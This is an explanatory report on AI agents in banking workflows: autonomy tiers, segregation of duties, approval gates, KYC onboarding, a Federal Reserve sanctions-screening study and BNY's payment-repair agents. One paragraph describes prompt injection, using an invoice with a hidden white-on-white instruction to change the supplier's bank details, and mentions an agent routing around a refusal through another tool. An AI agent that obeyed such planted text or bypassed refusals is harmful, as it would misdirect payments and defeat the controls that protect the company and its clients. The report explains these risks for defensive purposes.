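# AI agents in company workflows: customer onboarding, payments and internal decisions

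## What a business agent is and which company controls it enters

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps by using tools that can change records, send messages or move money. Companies have begun to give agents work that clerks and analysts used to do, such as checking a new client's papers, repairing a stuck payment or preparing a loan decision. This change is easiest to see in banks, because they must document their controls and their supervisors publish reports. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites BNY, a large American bank, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an in-house platform. Mike Hsu, the first author, is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

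A company that gives work to an agent already has rules about who may approve a payment, who may open which file, and who checks the result. It wrote those rules for employees and for software that does the same thing every time, and much of the trouble with business agents starts where the rules don't fit an agent.

### How an agent works

A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email or a payment instruction. Suppose an agent receives a supplier's invoice and an instruction to match it to a purchase order. The model chooses a tool, in this case a query to the purchasing database, and writes the request. Ordinary software around the model runs the query and returns the result. If the company ordered 40 chairs but the invoice bills for 44, the model chooses another tool, perhaps an email to the buyer. This loop of reading, choosing and acting continues,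 with no preset order of steps, until the model treats the task as finished or a limit stops it.

The model proposes an action in text, and other software executes it. The model therefore never operates the payment system directly, and the company can check the proposal before the software acts on it. The design method in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) is based on this separation.

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it only answers, and a person does whatever comes next. According to Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, an agent also breaks a goal into tasks, calls outside tools and data, keeps track of its progress between steps, and revises its plan. A chatbot's mistake about the chairs gives someone a wrong answer, while the same mistake by an agent with a payment tool means the supplier has already been paid.

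Companies also have long experience with robotic process automation, which uses software bots to click through screens according to fixed rules. A bot typically fails when it meets an unfamiliar invoice layout. An agent will usually interpret the layout and continue, which is useful but risky because the interpretation may be wrong. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) draws this contrast between static logic and probabilistic output. COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing bodies whose internal control framework is widely used, advises companies to treat the model's output as a claim that needs evidence and to ask beforehand whether simpler automation would do the job.

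How much harm an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which are easily confused. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes the two. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that follows a strict written procedure may still have a tool that wires money, while one that chooses its own steps may have read-only access.

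### Tiers of autonomy

Hsu and colleagues propose a common scale of agent autonomy for finance, adapted from the levels of automated driving. Each level defines what the agent does and who takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Business example | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but cannot act | Drafts a summary of an earnings call, which an analyst publishes under their own name | Nobody has to; a person is doing the work |
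| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | Drafts one email about a fee change, which a relationship manager edits and sends | The person, who never left the task |
| T2 | Runs a task of several steps, while a person approves every material action | Pulls credit data, verifies income and fills in a loan application, pausing before each write to a system | The person, at any moment |
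| T3 | Handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger fires | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalates any that involve a restricted security | A person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts within set limits with no approval at the time; software blocks anything outside them | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds under preset rules | The system, which falls back to a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |
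| U (unprofiled) | Unknown: nobody has specified its limits, its permitted actions or its fallback | A department's home-made agent with no written limits | Undefined, so the company must fix it, suspend it or formally accept the risk |

Banks let software decline card payments, the example for T4, long before language models existed. They could do so because the rules were narrow and the software could do little else. A higher level on the scale is therefore not necessarily more dangerous. T3 depends on a person who has not been following the case and must suddenly take it over. Hsu and colleagues think a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

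The tier applies to a deployment, meaning one installation with its own logins, tools and settings. A vendor cannot certify the tier in advance, because the same product carries a different risk in a test environment with read-only access than in production with a live payment login. The tier also depends on how people review the agent's actions in practice. If the software requires approval for every action but the log shows that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3. The tier, domain, permitted actions and controls together make up the agent's operating boundary, which are the limits it is supposed to stay within.

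### One loan application at rising levels of authority

Suppose a bakery applies for a loan and the model misreads its tax return, counting the one-off sale of an oven as regular income.

At T0 the error appears in a summary, and the loan officer makes the decision with the tax return at hand. At T1 it appears in a draft letter, which the officer may or may not correct. At T2 the agent proposes entering the inflated income in the loan system, the officer clicks to approve, and the error becomes a bank record under the officer's name. At T3 the agent completes the file by itself and asks for help only if it is unsure, so it does not flag a document it has confidently misread. At T4 the bakery receives a loan that it cannot service. The officer learns of it afterwards, and other applicants with similar tax returns may have been treated the same way.

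Han describes a similar progression in credit origination, in which an agent first retrieves credit data, then recommends terms, then issues terms that a person has approved, and finally approves, denies or prices the loan alone. The same model can be used at every stage, but the bank needs more evidence as the agent's authority grows, because a lender must be able to explain why it turned somebody down. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) puts the dividing line on its scale at the level where agents begin to act and "failures become actions rather than advice." One can therefore tell very little about a company's risk from an inventory that records only which model it uses.

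### The controls that were there before

In a comment letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorganChase lists practices it is adapting for agents. They include traceable actions, least-privilege access, escalation of higher-risk actions, human override and clear human accountability, most of which predate language models.

**Segregation of duties** is the rule that no single person may both create and approve the same payment or record. It protects against fraud, which then takes two people, and against honest mistakes, which a second person can catch. Companies usually enforce it through logins that let some users create entries and others approve them. An agent can undo this separation without breaking any written rule. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, by the consultancy Uniqus, gives the example of a single system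 identity that can propose, justify and post a credit adjustment to a customer's account. Splitting the work among several agents does not necessarily help. If one retrieves the data, another builds the transaction and a third submits it, every login can pass its own check even though the chain has no independent approver. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks companies whether they check for conflicts login by login or along the whole transaction. COSO adds a pair of duties that hardly existed before and that should also be kept separate. Whoever can change an agent's settings, such as the confidence level above which it posts an entry unaided, should not also approve its output.

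**Approval limits** let an employee commit the company to spending up to a set amount and require a senior person to approve anything larger. A limit per payment works partly because a person can make only so many payments in a day. An agent can make very many small payments, so the controls that Hsu and colleagues catalogue cap the number and speed of transactions as well as their value.

**Least privilege** means giving a person or program only the access that its task needs. It carries over to agents better than the other older controls because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement or pace. IMDA recommends enforcing it in the access system, because blocking an agent's access to a tool is more reliable than instructing the agent not to use it. This is difficult because authentication systems generally assume that each user is one unique individual, and authorisation systems assume fixed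 permissions. An agent may act for several employees with different rights, or start other agents and pass work to them. As an interim measure, IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department, and preventing people from granting an agent more access than they have themselves.

**The audit trail** is the record that lets someone establish later who did what, and on what grounds. An auditor can fill gaps in it by questioning an employee or rerunning a conventional credit model, but neither approach works well for an agent whose underlying model belongs to a vendor and changes on the vendor's schedule. In an experiment by Han on credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to push it across the lending threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original denial. The log therefore has to include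 the steps, the data and the model version as well as the decision. Many products offer less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, of which 10 provide detailed traces of their actions and 12 either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a rate limit.

**Independent review** comes from outside the team that runs the process. Banks speak of three lines: the business unit owns the risk, risk and compliance staff set conditions and challenge the unit, and internal audit examines the whole. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) applies this division to agents almost unchanged. The weak point is timing, because a yearly review is reliable only if the system stays the same between reviews. COSO wants companies to update their risk assessments whenever a model, a data source or a configuration changes.

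Most of these controls are designed for a person with one job and one login who works slowly enough for a colleague to step in. They also rely on workers being different from one another, since ten clerks will seldom all misread a form in the same way, whereas ten copies of an agent may well do so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies agents' speed and sameness as the points where the analogy with managing staff breaks down, because a failure can spread before anyone has time to escalate it.

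### The approval gate and how it fails

The usual safeguard is to bring a person back into the process. At an approval gate, the agent must stop until a person consents to the next action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, reserves these gates for costly or irreversible actions, which the person can approve, reject or modify. Routine actions go ahead and are logged. For actions in between, a person is notified and has a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel.

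IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests along similar lines. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60 percent of tickets without an engineer, mostly matters like password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

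**Prompt injection** is text in a document, email or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the content it is processing as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details, printed in white on a white background. An agent might follow this instruction even though a clerk would never see it. Better instructions to the model do not fully solve this problem, so *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires access checks and approval gates that work even when the model has followed the planted text. It also forbids the agent from using another tool or agent to get around a refusal.

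**Automation bias** is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It gets worse as the machine gets better, because a reviewer who has approved 200 correct proposals has little reason to read the next one closely. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. A low overrule rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean careless reviewers or a very good agent. Hsu and colleagues propose a more informative test, in which the company occasionally inserts a wrong proposal, blocks it from taking effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Automation bias can also add to the risk from planted instructions, as when one produces a plausible payment request and a tired approver approves it without checking.

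### What to ask about any agent

A useful description of what an agent may do lists forbidden actions as well as permitted ones. Hsu and colleagues outline an agent for payment exceptions that may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but may not move funds or contact customers. If it tries to move money, software blocks the call and logs the attempt.

The 2025 AI Agent Index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of its 30 agents. On enterprise platforms, the only option is sometimes to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A manager will hesitate to do either over one suspicious payment.

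An agent's actions differ in how easily they can be undone. Staff can easily discard a draft or correct an internal note, but a message to a customer is hard to take back, and Hsu and colleagues class released wire transfers and regulatory filings as irreversible. On actions alone, they rank a fully autonomous agent that only reads as a lower risk than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval, although access to sensitive data can change that.

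An agent cannot pay for its mistakes or be dismissed for them. IMDA holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. It also advises companies to define security and performance obligations in their vendor contracts. The accountable party is not always the one that pays, however. The cost of a misdirected payment can fall on the company, its customer, the vendor or an insurer, depending on the contracts, the applicable law and how soon somebody noticed the error.

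## Checking new clients at banks

Before a bank opens an account, it has to find out who the client is, who owns the client and what risk the client carries. The law requires these know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The bank can face penalties for taking on a sanctioned company, and an honest business may be unable to pay its staff if the bank turns it away.

Checking clients by hand is slow and expensive. In *The Know-Your-Customer Agentic AI Revolution*, Fantini, Rigoni and colleagues (2025) write that financial crime operations account for up to 5 percent of a bank's total costs, and that nearly half of periodic client reviews still rely on manual tasks, even at leading banks. They work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises banks on such projects and has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. A joint report by BCG and OpenAI attributes much of the delay in consumer credit to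 staff combining and summarising the results from identity, fraud and credit systems by hand before anyone makes a decision.

Marco Argenti, chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, argues in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that ordinary software has not taken over this work because too many cases fall outside the rules. A rule can reject an expired driver's licence, but somebody has to decide what to do about one that is about to expire. Argenti also disputes that people are the safer choice, because fraudsters mostly get in by tricking people and an analyst's instincts weaken after lunch or towards the end of a shift.

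### Who does what at each step

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, directly or through other companies. A politically exposed person holds a prominent public office, or is close to someone who does, and so carries a higher risk of bribery. Banks may accept such clients but must examine them more closely. Adverse news is press coverage that links an applicant to crime.

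The table shows a typical division of the work, combining the process that Fantini and colleagues describe with ordinary compliance practice. Banks differ most in the last column.

| Step | What an agent does | What fixed rules decide | What a person signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Reads passports and company papers, extracts the details, asks for missing items | Whether a document has expired, and whether the company number exists | Usually nothing, unless details conflict |
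| Beneficial owners | Traces ownership through charts and shareholder lists | The percentage at which an owner counts | The ownership structure, if it is complex or unclear |
| Sanctions and political exposure | Compares near matches and sets aside the false ones | Exact matches, and how similar a name must be for a second look | The decision on any serious match |
| Adverse news | Finds and summarises articles, and judges whether they concern the applicant | Which sources to search and how far back | Whether an allegation matters |
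| Risk rating | Gathers the facts and proposes a rating | Points for country, product and type of client | Any departure from the calculated score |
| Enhanced checks | Drafts questions about the source of the client's wealth and compares the answers with the papers | Which clients need these checks | The conclusion, often at senior level |
| Approval | Compiles the file and a recommendation | A block on approval while anything is missing | The approval, at least for high-risk clients |
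| Later refresh | Watches for changes in ownership, news and behaviour | Review dates and the events that trigger an early review | A higher rating or the closing of an account |

Checking who owns a client requires both reading documents and applying rules. Suppose a tile importer applies for an account, and a woman owns 40 percent of a holding company that owns 70 percent of the importer. She therefore indirectly owns 28 percent of the importer. Many countries set the threshold for identifying owners at 25 percent, so a bank there must identify her and check her name. The agent should find the two ownership percentages, which may be in a scanned shareholder list and a footnote to a chart. Ordinary code should then multiply them and apply the threshold, because it does both reliably.

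Goldman's agents also make judgements that are hard to write as rules. Argenti gives the example of a client and spouse who each own part of the same company, where the agent has to notice that the spouse needs a separate check. He calls these "micro decisions within boundaries", which the agent reaches by reasoning.

The order of the steps also matters. In the process Fantini and colleagues describe, the risk assessment comes early and determines which documents the bank will request. If the agent wrongly rates the tile importer as low risk, it requests fewer documents, often leaving out those that would have exposed the mistake. A bank can guard against this by recalculating the rating once the file is complete.

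BCG has published two different designs for the approval step. In its report with OpenAI, the agent reads the results of the identity, sanctions, fraud and credit checks and writes a summary that includes how confident it is. The bank keeps its existing controls, and a person reviews every case before the bank approves, declines or changes the offer. This agent is at T0 on Hsu and colleagues' scale because it only reads and suggests. Fantini and colleagues describe a design closer to T3, in which agents handle an ordinary application from start to finish and account opening takes minutes. Staff are still involved, but they handle only high-risk or urgent tasks, so most applications never reach them.

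Banks used to update a client's file by reopening it every few years. Fantini and colleagues want agents to update it continuously, repeating most of the earlier steps whenever the client's ownership or circumstances change. They expect this to cut review time by up to 60 percent. Continuous checking would catch a change of owner sooner, but it can also produce a false match for a long-standing client who is about to pay salaries.

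### What the banks have announced

Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, told analysts in January 2026 that client onboarding was among the bank's first six areas for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Ditches Consumer Credit as AI Takes Center Stage*. In February the bank announced that it was building agents on Claude, Anthropic's language model, for onboarding and trade accounting.

Goldman's developers had already used a version of Claude in a coding agent for about two years. For the new system, engineers from both companies sat with the bank's specialists, watched how they used their computers and looked for where work piled up. The agents they built review documents, extract the names of people and companies, and decide whether to request another document. The process still includes fixed rules and human reviewers.

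Argenti expects the same group of people to handle five to ten times as many cases, or to finish them sooner. This is the bank's own forecast. If it comes true, each case will get between a fifth and a tenth of the human attention it gets now. That may be enough if the agent reliably identifies the cases that need more, which a bank would have to measure. American Banker describes the agents as planned and gives no launch date or error rate.

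In the same article, Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, also says that Claude will admit uncertainty when the data is ambiguous and that each output comes with references to its sources. These references help a reviewer check what the agent wrote, but they are less useful for finding what it left out. If the agent never found one of a client's owners, the summary won't mention that owner, so the reviewer will have no reference to follow.

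Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, is more cautious and wants several layers of safeguards. He points out that software can check many of the outputs in trade accounting, for instance by comparing a settlement amount with the ledger. This is only partly true of client checks. Software can look up a company number in the register, but no database can confirm that a client's account of how he became rich is plausible. Bandyopadhyay also expects banks to test language models as rigorously as any other quantitative model, although US supervisors have withdrawn the model-risk guidance that covered anti-money-laundering systems.

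Banking Exchange reported that JPMorgan's commercial and investment bank had picked client onboarding and credit processing as early targets for AI. The bank later told the trade press that a new onboarding system would be in production by the end of April 2026. According to WatersTechnology's *How banks are utilizing new AI forms in their KYC process*, a process that took up to five days would take less than a minute. The bank calls the design "agentic-first", meaning that agents run the whole sequence of steps instead of helping with parts of an existing one.

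JPMorgan's figure of under a minute is a forecast, not a measured result. A person can't read a client file in that time, so if the forecast covers the whole process, ordinary clients must pass without anyone approving them individually. J.P. Morgan's payments business has described the central problem as deciding what to delegate to a machine, at what thresholds and under what conditions. Since a system that approved everybody would be even faster, a time saving doesn't show whether those decisions are sound.

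In Risk.net's *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*, executives from ING and Standard Chartered described plans to use agents in onboarding. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, found that by July 2026 major American banks were moving beyond chatbots and giving agents operational jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management.

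Fantini and colleagues add several cases from unnamed banks. One large European bank uses an assistant that compiles and summarises client files and makes recommendations, such as lowering a client's risk rating. BCG reports that it more than halves the time analysts need for this work. Another tool, at a bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system, checks the quality of finished files and cuts that work by more than half. A system that writes to clients for missing information was still at the planning stage. Both figures are BCG's, and they measure effort rather than how many bad clients got through or how many good ones the banks turned away. Recommendations to lower a rating need particular care because a lower rating means lighter checks from then on.

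### What a Federal Reserve study measured

Sanctions screening is the step with the best public evidence. Names in an application rarely match a sanctions list letter for letter, so banks use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are. One common method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other. By this count, NPC International is one change away from NVC International, a different company, but twelve away from N.P.C. Int'l, the same company.

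These names come from the test data in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025). The two Federal Reserve Board researchers took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists. They made 2,756 pairs by matching each name or address with four strings: an identical one, an unrelated one, a plausible variant, and a deceptively similar one that should not match. The language model GPT-4o wrote the variants and the deceptive strings, and the researchers reviewed them. Eight other language models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, then scored every pair from 0 to 100, as did the fuzzy methods.

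The larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11 percent more of the true ones. The smaller models found just as many true matches and cut false ones by 80 percent. The comparison was fair because the researchers had first tidied the text for the fuzzy methods, for instance by removing punctuation and expanding "Ltd" to "Limited". This preparation reduced the language models' lead over the average fuzzy method in finding true matches from 40 percent to about 17 percent, but hardly changed the reduction in false matches. A bank with badly prepared data could therefore get part of the benefit from routine programming.

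The language models' scores were also much more extreme, mostly near 0 or 100, whereas the fuzzy methods' scores were more spread out. Allen and Hatfield see a practical benefit, since a bank can set a high threshold for a match without losing many true ones. But if a language model scores a true match at 5, no reasonable threshold will catch it, whereas a compliance officer who worries about missed matches can catch more of them with a fuzzy system by lowering the threshold.

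The main drawback of the language models was that they were slow. The larger ones took about three minutes on average for 400 comparisons, which the fuzzy methods finished in seven thousandths of a second. At that rate, comparing one applicant with 10,000 list entries in sequence would take 75 minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade. The system first accepts exact matches. It then calculates a fuzzy score for the remaining pairs, rejects those below 45 and accepts those above 98. Only the pairs in between go to a language model. This cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers chose the two limits using their own data, and a bank would have to find its own. They expect payment systems to need such a cascade, while onboarding, where a short delay is acceptable, could use language models more freely.

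The study has limits that matter for a bank. It covers ten countries that all use the Roman alphabet, while the most common original languages on the US lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The researchers left out the names of individuals because the lists contain so many different spellings of them. Half of the pairs were true matches, whereas nearly all real applicants are innocent. A language model wrote the near matches, so they may be easy for language models to tell apart. The tested models are well over a year old, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate.

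People's names are harder to match because many people share one. In *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), OpenSanctions, a supplier of sanctions data, describes its experiments using language models to work out whether two entries on sanctioned or politically exposed people referred to the same person. A language model can use the sort of context friends use to identify someone, such as a school or former girlfriend, which conventional name matching ignores. The approach is promising for common names, but Allen and Hatfield tested only organisations and addresses, so their figures don't show how well it works for people.

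Their study also tests a model that only compares two strings, a much smaller task than working through a client file. BCG and OpenAI suggest how to test the rest of that work. A bank would measure whether a KYC agent retrieves the right documents, whether any are missing, and whether they support each statement in its summary. It would also examine the agent's plan. In their lending example, an agent uses every tool correctly but checks only the applicant's income, not their credit history. An onboarding agent could make the same kind of mistake by examining two owners thoroughly and skipping the third.

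### What a small error rate does to 100,000 applicants

In an invented but realistic case, 100 of 100,000 applicants are illicit. The agent catches 90 of them and misses 10, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest applicants, or 4,995. Analysts therefore receive 5,085 flagged files, of which fewer than 2 percent concern an illicit applicant. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing them would take one person about a year. That person would spend nearly all of the time clearing honest applicants and may well start to clear files by habit.

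This is why banks care so much about false alarms. If a better model cut them by 92 percent, as in Allen and Hatfield's test, about 400 would remain beside the 90 real cases, and nearly one in five flagged files would be a real case. Analysts would then have good reason to read each flagged file properly. A bank can't assume it will get the same reduction across a whole onboarding process, but even half that reduction would save a lot of work.

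A human team with the same error rates would produce the same totals, but its errors would be distributed differently. Suppose the human errors are scattered, so that any illicit application has a 10 percent chance of slipping past a tired or hurried analyst. A criminal group that submits 50 applications can expect about 5 to succeed and 45 to fail, and the failures will alert the bank. Now suppose the agent's errors have one common cause, such as a type of trust document that it always misreads. Its measured error rate may still be 10 percent, because a tenth of the illicit applicants in the test used such a document. But a group that discovers the weakness can use that type of document in all 50 applications, and all of them will succeed.

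A second check also helps much less when it makes the same errors as the first. If a second analyst independently misses 10 percent of what reaches her, she will miss only 1 of the 10 applicants the first check missed. Another copy of the same agent will probably misread the same trust document and miss all 10. Fantini and colleagues describe a large European bank with an AI system that independently re-tests the results of the first review and saves up to 30 percent of the human effort there. How much protection this gives depends on whether the two checks use different models, data or at least methods.

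Shared errors also hurt honest applicants. If three banks each wrongly flag 5 percent of honest applicants, independently and at random, only one in 8,000 will be flagged by all three. But if the banks use the same model and it wrongly flags people with a certain unusual surname, those people will be flagged at all three banks.

Human errors are not fully independent either, since analysts share a manual and training. Systematic errors are also easier to fix. If a bank discovers that its agent misread a trust document, it can correct the agent and rerun every old file, which it can't do with the lapses of 40 analysts. But the bank has to find the error first, and it can't do that from the average error rate.

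### How one mistake travels through the file

In the case of the tile importer, suppose the scan is poor and the agent reads the holding company's 70 percent as 60. The woman's share falls from 28 to 24 percent, just under the threshold, and she drops out of the list of owners. Each later step works correctly, but on an incomplete list. Screening returns no match because it never receives her name, the search for adverse news doesn't cover her, and the risk rating comes out low because no listed owner is a concern. The agent writes a clear summary of a file with no open questions, and a reviewer approves it.

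When a document is incomplete, an agent can invent an owner or a link between two companies, as language models sometimes do. A false link to a sanctioned firm may lead to enhanced checks, a high risk rating and a refusal. Later steps can make the error look better supported than it is. If the agent records a false match as a fact, its summary may list the sanctions result, the high risk rating and the enhanced checks as three reasons for concern, although all of them come from the same mistake.

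Banks can limit this by storing each fact with its source and by checking whatever they can with ordinary code. For example, a company's ownership shares should add up to 100 percent, so a total of 90 would have exposed the misread scan. Reviewers can also catch errors that don't show in the summary by opening the shareholder list itself, at least for a sample of files.

### Honest applicants without an explanation

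Banks often tell applicants very little about why they were rejected, partly because many countries forbid banks from telling clients about suspicions they have reported. An applicant who shares a name with a sanctioned person may therefore never learn that a copy of a birth certificate would have shown they were someone else.

Agents could improve client checks by asking for missing documents within seconds and at any hour. They could also make the checks worse, because a language model can always produce a fluent reason for a refusal, whether or not that reason led to the decision. Matching by context makes refusals harder to contest, since an applicant can correct a wrong date of birth much more easily than a general impression that his career resembles that of someone on a list. A usable record would name the list entry and the details that did and did not match, so that a complaints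 officer can tell what evidence would change the outcome.

### Applicants who set out to deceive

An agent that extracts data from a document mainly checks whether the contents make sense, so it can miss a good forgery, in which the name, date and company number all agree. The strongest defence is to get the facts from a source the applicant doesn't control, such as a company register or the authority that issued the passport. This works less well for a foreign trust deed, because there may be no public register to check.

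Argenti responds to such worries by arguing that fraudsters already use AI to produce their material, and that it is unfair to leave human analysts to face it alone. He favours combining human judgement with what he calls "AI obsessiveness", because software notices very subtle details. This is reasonable, and he doesn't claim that agents can do without people. But he gives no figures on how many forgeries analysts or software catch, so his argument doesn't show how much of the work a bank should hand over to agents.

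Faster answers also make it easier for fraudsters to learn what passes. A fraudster who waits five days for each answer can make about 73 attempts in a year. With an answer every minute, he could make more than 1,400 in a day, changing one detail each time, if the bank lets him. Fantini and colleagues want the system to point out gaps to customers instantly. This helps an honest applicant who forgot a page, but a dishonest one can also learn what to fix. Banks can limit repeated attempts from the same device or address. They can also point out missing papers at once without revealing which details raised suspicion, though this leaves some honest applicants with no idea what went wrong.

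Random checks by people don't have this drawback. Suppose analysts examine the original papers for 2 percent of the accounts that an agent opened by itself. A fraudster who opens one account will probably escape review. But if a group has used the misread trust document to open 50 accounts, analysts have a 64 percent chance of examining at least one of them.

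## Payment operations: BNY's digital employees

Some bank payments get stuck for trivial reasons, such as a missing country code. BNY, the American bank whose staff build their own agents, now uses agents it calls digital employees to do some of the repairs. The bank moves $2.5 trillion a day, according to a May 2026 case study by Microsoft, which sells BNY cloud computing and AI tools. Most of the public evidence on these agents comes from BNY's executives, Microsoft and analysts who have worked with the bank, and it covers speed much more than accuracy.

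### What a digital employee is

A digital employee at BNY is a bundle of agents that share one login. It has an avatar, an employee number in the corporate directory and a human supervisor, who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. BNY calls a bundle without a login a "solution", according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*. Robin Vince, the bank's chief executive, said the bundle "can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment" when it has a login and an email address.

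BNY's digital employees run on Eliza, the bank's in-house AI platform, which provides access to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in one place. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* credits the bank's progress to building the platform first, then training staff, and only then launching agents in core operations. Because of this order, BNY didn't have to add access limits, monitoring and logs to a system not designed for them.

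At BNY, an idea for an agent goes through sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and model-risk evaluations before it becomes a working agent. The bank is exploring a tool that would let any employee record a workflow and have Eliza draft the instructions for a new digital worker. Microsoft reports that this takes about an hour, down from weeks. If many employees use the tool, the review boards could receive many more proposals.

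The number of digital employees roughly doubled in under a year. Forrester reported in May 2026 that more than 130 were in production, up from 70 less than a year earlier. BNY had announced more than 100 by October 2025. *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) reported 134 in February, some of them doing jobs that people had done the year before. American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not a destroyer* (2026) put the number at about 140 on March 31. In July, BNY's management told analysts that the AI figures it had published in April were all rising, but gave no new numbers in that answer (Benzinga, *Bank of New York Mellon Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

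This count is a poor measure of how much work the agents do. Each digital employee has roughly two dozen skills, according to *BNY's CEO on the firm's newest crop of managers*, Briefly's summary of an interview with Vince. The bank can therefore give its agents much more work without adding new ones to the directory.

### How an agent repairs a payment

BNY's payments team used to make thousands of manual corrections a day to country codes, addresses and the routing fields that direct a payment from bank to bank. The bank first tried robotic process automation, but engineers had to script the bots' steps for every screen, across both old and new systems. Rachel Lewis, who runs payment operations, says maintaining the bots took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs.

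In the spring of 2025 her team and BNY's engineers built the first digital employee for payments, with one narrow task. For example, a client might pay a vendor whose address is given only as "York", which could be in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. The payment can't go through until the country code is right. The agent reads the address, queries a mapping service to find out which York the client meant, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

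The table separates what Microsoft describes from what an outsider can only infer.

| Stage | What Microsoft describes | What one has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment | It probably needs other details too, such as the country of the vendor's bank, to choose between two towns |
| Correcting | It looks up the address and validates the country code | Software presumably stops it from changing the amount or the account number |
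| Escalating | No rule for when the agent must give up | An address that fits two countries equally well should go to a person without a proposed answer |
| Releasing | A person reviews the corrected payment | That person, or a colleague, releases the money |

If a person has to approve every corrected payment, this agent is at T2 on Hsu and colleagues' scale. That would fit Vince's general description of digital employees in Business Chief's *BNY CEO*, in which one does about three quarters of a job, then shows its work to the person responsible for the process. But Axios describes digital employees as running "autonomously or semi-autonomously", so others may well be at a higher tier than this one.

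The narrow task also limits the damage from a mistake. The account number and the bank's identifier largely determine where the money goes, so a payment with the wrong York in the address is more likely to get stuck again than to reach the wrong person. The wrong address could also cause trouble in sanctions screening, which considers countries. An agent that repaired routing fields could do more harm, because a wrong entry there can send the payment to the wrong bank.

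Lewis reports that checks which used to take five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80 percent. These are large improvements for clients waiting for money, but the number of open investigations falls whenever staff close cases faster, even if they close some incorrectly. It is also unclear whether the 30 seconds include the human review. If they do, the reviewer has very little time to notice if the agent has picked the wrong town.

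A second digital employee answers clients who ask about their payments. When a fund manager in Hong Kong writes at 2 a.m. New York time about an unsettled transfer, the agent judges the message's urgency, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply, which waits in a queue for a human manager. BNY says such inquiries used to take days and now take less than a day. A mistake in a reply would mislead a client but wouldn't move any money.

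On the April earnings call, Vince said that in 2026 BNY would move from separate AI tools to whole processes, "reducing manual touch points" and strengthening controls, according to Benzinga's *Full Transcript* (2026). Manual touch points include both retyping an address and reviewing a corrected payment. The bank could remove the retyping and keep the review, so how much protection remains depends on which touch points it removes.

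### What a login solves and what it leaves open

An agent without its own login usually works under the login of the employee who started it, or under a shared system account. An investigator then can't tell whether the agent or the employee changed a payment address. A separate login shows which one made the change. It also lets the bank suspend one agent without locking out a person or stopping the other agents, and give that agent access to payment addresses but not to everything else a clerk can open.

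The login identifies only the digital employee as a whole. If it contains one agent that reads addresses and another that edits records, the log has to record which of them made a mistake. Eliza can also run models from several suppliers, so BNY could replace the model behind a digital employee overnight and keep the same employee number and the good reviews earned with the old model.

Every digital employee at BNY has a human manager, and staff answer for agents as they would for junior workers, says Leigh-Ann Russell, its chief information officer, in Evident's *Rise of AI managers*. Naming one person is better than leaving a committee to decide who is responsible after something goes wrong. But a manager can ask a junior clerk to explain a mistake and then retrain them, whereas an agent's manager may depend on engineers for any change, and the fault may lie with the model, the instructions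 or the mapping service. This responsibility means little unless the manager can at least suspend the agent and refuse changes to it.

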